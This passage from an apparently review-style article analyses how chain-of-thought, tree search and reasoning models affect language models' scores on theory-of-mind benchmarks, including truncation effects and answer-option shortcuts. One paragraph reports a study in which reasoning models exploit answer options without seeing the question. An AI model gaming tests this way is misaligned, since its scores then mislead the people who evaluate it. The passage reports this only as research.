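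The gains may be somewhat overstated. The main results use whichever of the four ways of combining scores did best, which a user wouldn't know in advance. Most scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 questions per order. The verifier is also larger than the models it helps and was trained on correct answers to questions about the same kind of story. Wu and colleagues didn't test how well it would do if trained to answer the questions itself.

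It did transfer to a set of hand-written false-belief stories, though the better models gained less. Qwen3-4B rose from 84.4% to 89.4% and Qwen3-8B from 84.8% to 88.8%.

### Why partial readings of a mind are hard to judge

In the Game of 24, anyone can check whether 4, 4 and 10 can still make 24. Hi-ToM's steps can also be checked, because fixed rules determine what every character believes after every line. Wu and colleagues could therefore label each step automatically, and Lei and colleagues used the same rules to reach 100% with newer models and no branching. Most social situations have no such rules, so a model has to judge a partial interpretation by how plausible it seems.

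A model may also find the truth more plausible than a false belief. If it knows that the milk is now almond milk, it may prefer a line of reasoning that ends with almond milk, even when the character didn't see the swap. Suppose an evaluator always makes this mistake when it can. It will then answer a false-belief question correctly only if every candidate is correct. If each candidate has a 56% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the results would be:

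| Candidates | False-belief questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 6% |

With such an evaluator, more search makes the answers worse. ToT's 15.75% on BigToM is in this range, and its losses were mostly on questions about false beliefs, as this explanation predicts. However, the same bias should have improved its answers about true beliefs, but they got slightly worse on BigToM and only slightly better on ToMi.

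Self-consistency also scored about the same as a single chain, which suggests that chains for the same question often agree, leaving the evaluator little to choose from. The candidates may therefore have been worse than ordinary CoT chains. Wilf and colleagues don't report how often a correct candidate lost the vote, a figure that would settle this.

Wu and colleagues' results fit the explanation better. The small models wrote enough correct traces for a good evaluator to find, but voting failed to select them. Du and colleagues found no such harm from ToT, perhaps because their model was much better than GPT-3.5 at belief questions and so judged them better. They don't separate false beliefs from true ones, so their result can't confirm this.

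People sometimes disagree about the right reading, and an evaluator can hardly be reliable on questions where they do. Kim and colleagues had 510 people answer 600 BigToM questions and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. Many of the others had incoherent stories or debatable answers. This disagreement doesn't explain ToT's failure on BigToM, since ToT got only 23.0% of the questions about what a character with a false belief believes right, while people agreed on those questions 94% of the time.

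Goals are a clearer case of several readings fitting the same evidence. Compared with answering directly, thought-tracing improved all four ordinary models' answers about beliefs on MMToM-QA but worsened their answers about goals. Kim and colleagues read the traces and found that when a person kept coming across an object without touching it, the models often guessed that the person wanted it. People would usually conclude the opposite, because someone who has found what they want stops looking.

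## Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being prompted to, so testing them shows how more step-by-step reasoning affects accuracy on social questions. In the most detailed comparison, the extra reasoning often lowered accuracy, but the experiment's output limit probably cut off many of the long chains before they reached an answer.

### Nine models on three benchmarks

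Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones, counting each Qwen3 model once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. The benchmarks included Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs nested up to the fourth order. Another, ToMATO, consists of conversations between two role-playing language models. In one, Liam tells his friend Ethan that something is clearly bothering him and asks what is really going on, and the question is how Liam feels at that moment. A third, ToMBench, covers beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks. One of its questions is why a manager nods at an employee just after looking through his review form.

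The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the non-reasoning model and then for the reasoning model:

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
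| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model won all five comparisons on ToMBench, lost all five on ToMATO and won two of the five on Hi-ToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "consistently fail to outperform" the others, but the ToMBench results contradict this. In their abstract, they write more accurately that reasoning models don't consistently do better. Some of the losses are tiny, such as o3's half-point loss on ToMATO.

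The losses were mostly on nested beliefs. Qwen3-8B did as well on ToMATO's first-order belief questions with thinking on as with it off, but 10 points worse on the second-order ones. On Hi-ToM, every reasoning model beat its non-reasoning counterpart at the first order, but at the fourth order DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%.

### Longer chains and more errors

Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a large peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers tended to be shorter. They call this "slow thinking collapse".

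This alone doesn't show that length causes errors. Suppose a model writes short chains for 100 easy questions and gets 95 right, and writes long chains for 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Long chains would account for 60 of its 65 errors even if length caused none of them. R1 did write longer answers to higher-order questions. The pattern also appears outside social reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones, on benchmarks that included competition mathematics.

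Two more experiments avoid this problem by varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions. OpenAI's models have a reasoning-effort setting. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference.

Gong and colleagues capped the open models' thinking at a fixed number of tokens. When a model reached the cap, the program inserted an end-of-thinking marker, which forced the model to answer. Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO, a cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4% to 72.8%.

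In these results, a moderate amount of reasoning did much better than none on nested beliefs. Even at its lowest effort, o3 still reasons, and it scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B scored 15 points higher with capped thinking than with thinking off.

Plain CoT also helped the non-reasoning models on Hi-ToM, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. However, the paper's main comparison gives higher starting scores for both, 69.4% and 58.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With those starting scores, the gains are about half as large.

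The baseline scores may already reflect some reasoning. Gong and colleagues print a Hi-ToM prompt that tells the model to give a step-by-step analysis before the answer. If the non-reasoning models got the same instruction in the main comparison, that comparison was between short and long chains of thought. Ariel and colleagues also found that many models write out their reasoning even when asked for a direct answer.

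### The 2,048-token limit

Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it. A token of English text averages four to five characters, so the limit falls at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors peak. If a chain reaches the limit before the model answers, the question counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was.

The paper doesn't report how many answers the limit cut off, but a second set of results suggests that there were many. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TimeHC-RL*, tested three of the same models on Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions:

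| Model | Gong, 3rd order | Gong, 4th order | Hou, 3rd order | Hou, 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 38.3% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 19.6% | 70% | 69% |
| o3 | 62.5% | 46.7% | 72% | 70% |

The two studies roughly agree on GPT-4o, which writes short answers, but differ by 41 to 49 points on R1, which writes long ones. A difference in question difficulty should have affected GPT-4o as well. Newer models also did well on Hi-ToM with plain CoT, scoring 76–92% in tests by Lei and colleagues.

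The output limit could also explain the results of the two controlled experiments. OpenAI's output limits normally include hidden reasoning, so o3 would run out of tokens before answering more often at high effort. A cap on thinking may help mainly by guaranteeing an answer. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a cap of 2,000 tokens, just below the output limit. If long thinking were itself the problem, a much lower cap should have worked better.

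Truncation may not be the only cause. Qwen3-8B did best with a cap of 1,000 or 1,500 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so longer thinking may have done this smaller model some harm. But when Hou, Gao and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model think for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish, its accuracy rose from 55% to 58% on third-order questions and from 42% to 49% on fourth-order ones. With about 120 questions per order, neither gain is conclusive. Repeating the experiment by Gong and colleagues with a much higher output limit, and counting the unfinished answers separately, would help test whether longer thinking itself does harm.

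They explain the collapse by arguing that social reasoning has few intermediate steps that a model can check, so a long chain adds noise and may replace a correct initial answer. Their results fit this explanation poorly. Extra effort hurt on Hi-ToM, whose fixed rules make it the easiest of the three benchmarks to check, but did little harm on the more ambiguous ToMATO and ToMBench.

### Removing the answer options

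Each Hi-ToM question has 15 answer options. Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often stopped following the story and instead looked for reasons why an option might be right. They call this the option-matching shortcut. When they removed the options and had the models name the location themselves, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7% to 51.0%.

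The "shortcut" lowers the score on Hi-ToM, but in other tests reasoning models do use the answer options to their advantage. In one experiment in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models saw the answer options without the question. Every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning one, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above guessing. Hi-ToM's options offer less to exploit because they are all containers, such as a red box or a blue drawer.

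Going through 15 containers also uses tokens. Removing them should shorten the chains and let more chains finish within the token limit, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

### Stopping at the third "wait"

Gong and colleagues based two interventions on these findings. The first, Slow-to-Fast, tracks the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they re-check something or change direction. When the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, the program inserts an instruction to answer by intuition.

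The second, Think-to-Match, also hides the answer options while the model thinks. The program reveals them at the third "wait" or when the thinking ends, whichever comes first. The model then picks the option that best fits its conclusion.

Slow-to-Fast raised the Hi-ToM scores of all five models tested. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output gained the most, rising from 57.1% to 70.1%, while Qwen3-32B gained only 0.2 points. On ToMBench, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.9.

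The results for Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM put the first intervention in perspective:

| Setting | Correct |
|---|---|
| Thinking off | 55.8% |
| Thinking on | 48.1% |
| Thinking on, Slow-to-Fast | 55.7% |
| Thinking on, no answer options | 62.9% |
| Thinking on, with the best fixed cap | 70.6% |

Slow-to-Fast only brought the model back to its score with thinking off, and the much simpler cap scored 15 points higher. However, the cap had an advantage because the researchers chose its best value after seeing the results.

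Think-to-Match improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on the other two benchmarks, where a question can have many reasonable answers and the options help define what is being asked. For example, one ToMBench question is about why a girl smiles at her friend on a playground. Without seeing the options, the model inferred that the smile might mean they had agreed to go to the park, which was not one of the four options.

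Gong and colleagues recommend that models adapt the amount of reasoning to each question. As evidence, they compare Qwen3-32B's correct answers with thinking on and off. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, the model got 58 right both ways, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for every question would score 61%, compared with 45% for thinking alone. But any two imperfect runs will succeed on somewhat different questions, even if neither has a particular strength. They don't compare two runs in the same mode, which would show how much of the difference is noise.

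### Following events and reading situations

Hou, Gao and colleagues provide a cleaner test of reasoning itself. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the same mix of social questions. One copy learned to answer by intuition and the other to think first. The table also includes their scores for three larger models:

| Model | Hi-ToM, 3rd order | Hi-ToM, 4th order | ToMBench | Social IQa |
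|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained to answer directly | 60% | 53% | 79% | 81% |
| 7B, trained to think first | 67% | 60% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 32% | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| o3 | 72% | 70% | 84% | 86% |

Thinking before answering raised scores by 7 points on Hi-ToM and lowered them by 2 to 3 points on ToMBench and Social IQa. The Social IQa drop is only about four questions, so it is safer to say that thinking didn't help there. R1 shows the same pattern when compared with GPT-4o. These results suggest that written reasoning helps a model keep track of who saw what, but adds little when it has to judge how people in an everyday situation would feel or react.

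Reasoning sometimes helps more with feelings than with beliefs, though. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on persuasion dialogues with thinking on and off. Thinking helped most on questions about emotions. It lowered scores on beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points, which could be chance, and lowered the 35B model's score on intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%, which is less likely to be chance. *PerSo* explains that people in these dialogues tend to state their beliefs openly but show their emotions only in subtle cues. In the ToMATO results, o3 likewise beat GPT-4o on emotions by 3.5 points but scored slightly lower on the other four kinds of mental state. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, also found that extended thinking helped with social intent, where the literal reading of a remark is often wrong.

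Reasoning may also make models harder to mislead. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Claude a set of psychological tests with thinking on and off. Claude got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories either way. On 14 new questions that slightly alter a familiar test, it earned 71% of the points with thinking on and 50% with it off. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why.

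Thinking didn't help with every variation. In another story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although anyone entering the room could see that the flower wasn't there. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. They used so few questions that their results only suggest this.

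Chain-of-thought prompting helped on similar stories before there were reasoning models. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023), GPT-4 improved from about 79% to 100% on 16 short scenarios, each run 20 times. The instruction to think step by step accounted for about 10 of the 21 percentage points. The rest came from adding two solved examples, both about people who had missed a change. Those examples may have shown the model which answer to give as well as how to reason.

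### Mathematics, facts and other tasks

The difference between following events and reading situations fits a broader pattern. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 110 papers and collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering. On average, CoT added 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. They don't count this difference as an advantage for CoT, because CoT also uses more computation.

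Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same. The gain from CoT reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but was small or absent on Social IQa and other common-sense questions. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They attribute most of CoT's benefit to carrying out calculations or other symbolic steps rather than planning them.

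"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if there is a natural, widely accepted formal system for solving it, and includes object-tracking tasks in that category. By that definition, Hi-ToM is close to symbolic, since a script can work out every answer, while Social IQa is not. One would therefore expect CoT to help on Hi-ToM but not on Social IQa, and Hou, Gao and colleagues found this in their tests.

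Multi-hop questions fit the pattern less well. Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain from CoT on MuSiQue, although Shao and colleagues had found a 13-point gain with a GPT-3.5 model. Reasoning models seem to have an advantage on longer chains of facts. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 480 three-hop and 166 six-hop questions in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3 68.9%. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B from 39.0% to 47.8%. Of the reasoning models with a direct non-reasoning counterpart, only GLM-Z1-air scored lower than its counterpart, by about 3 points. These results agree with o4-mini's smaller compositionality gap.

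More reasoning can also lower accuracy on tasks that don't involve other people's minds. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites an experiment in which the reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3% lower than GPT-4o on tasks from cognitive psychology. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

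Thinking does not generally lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models, though they did very poorly with it on in some of the tests by Gong and colleagues. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using questions chosen to reveal overthinking, and found little evidence that thinking significantly lowered their accuracy.
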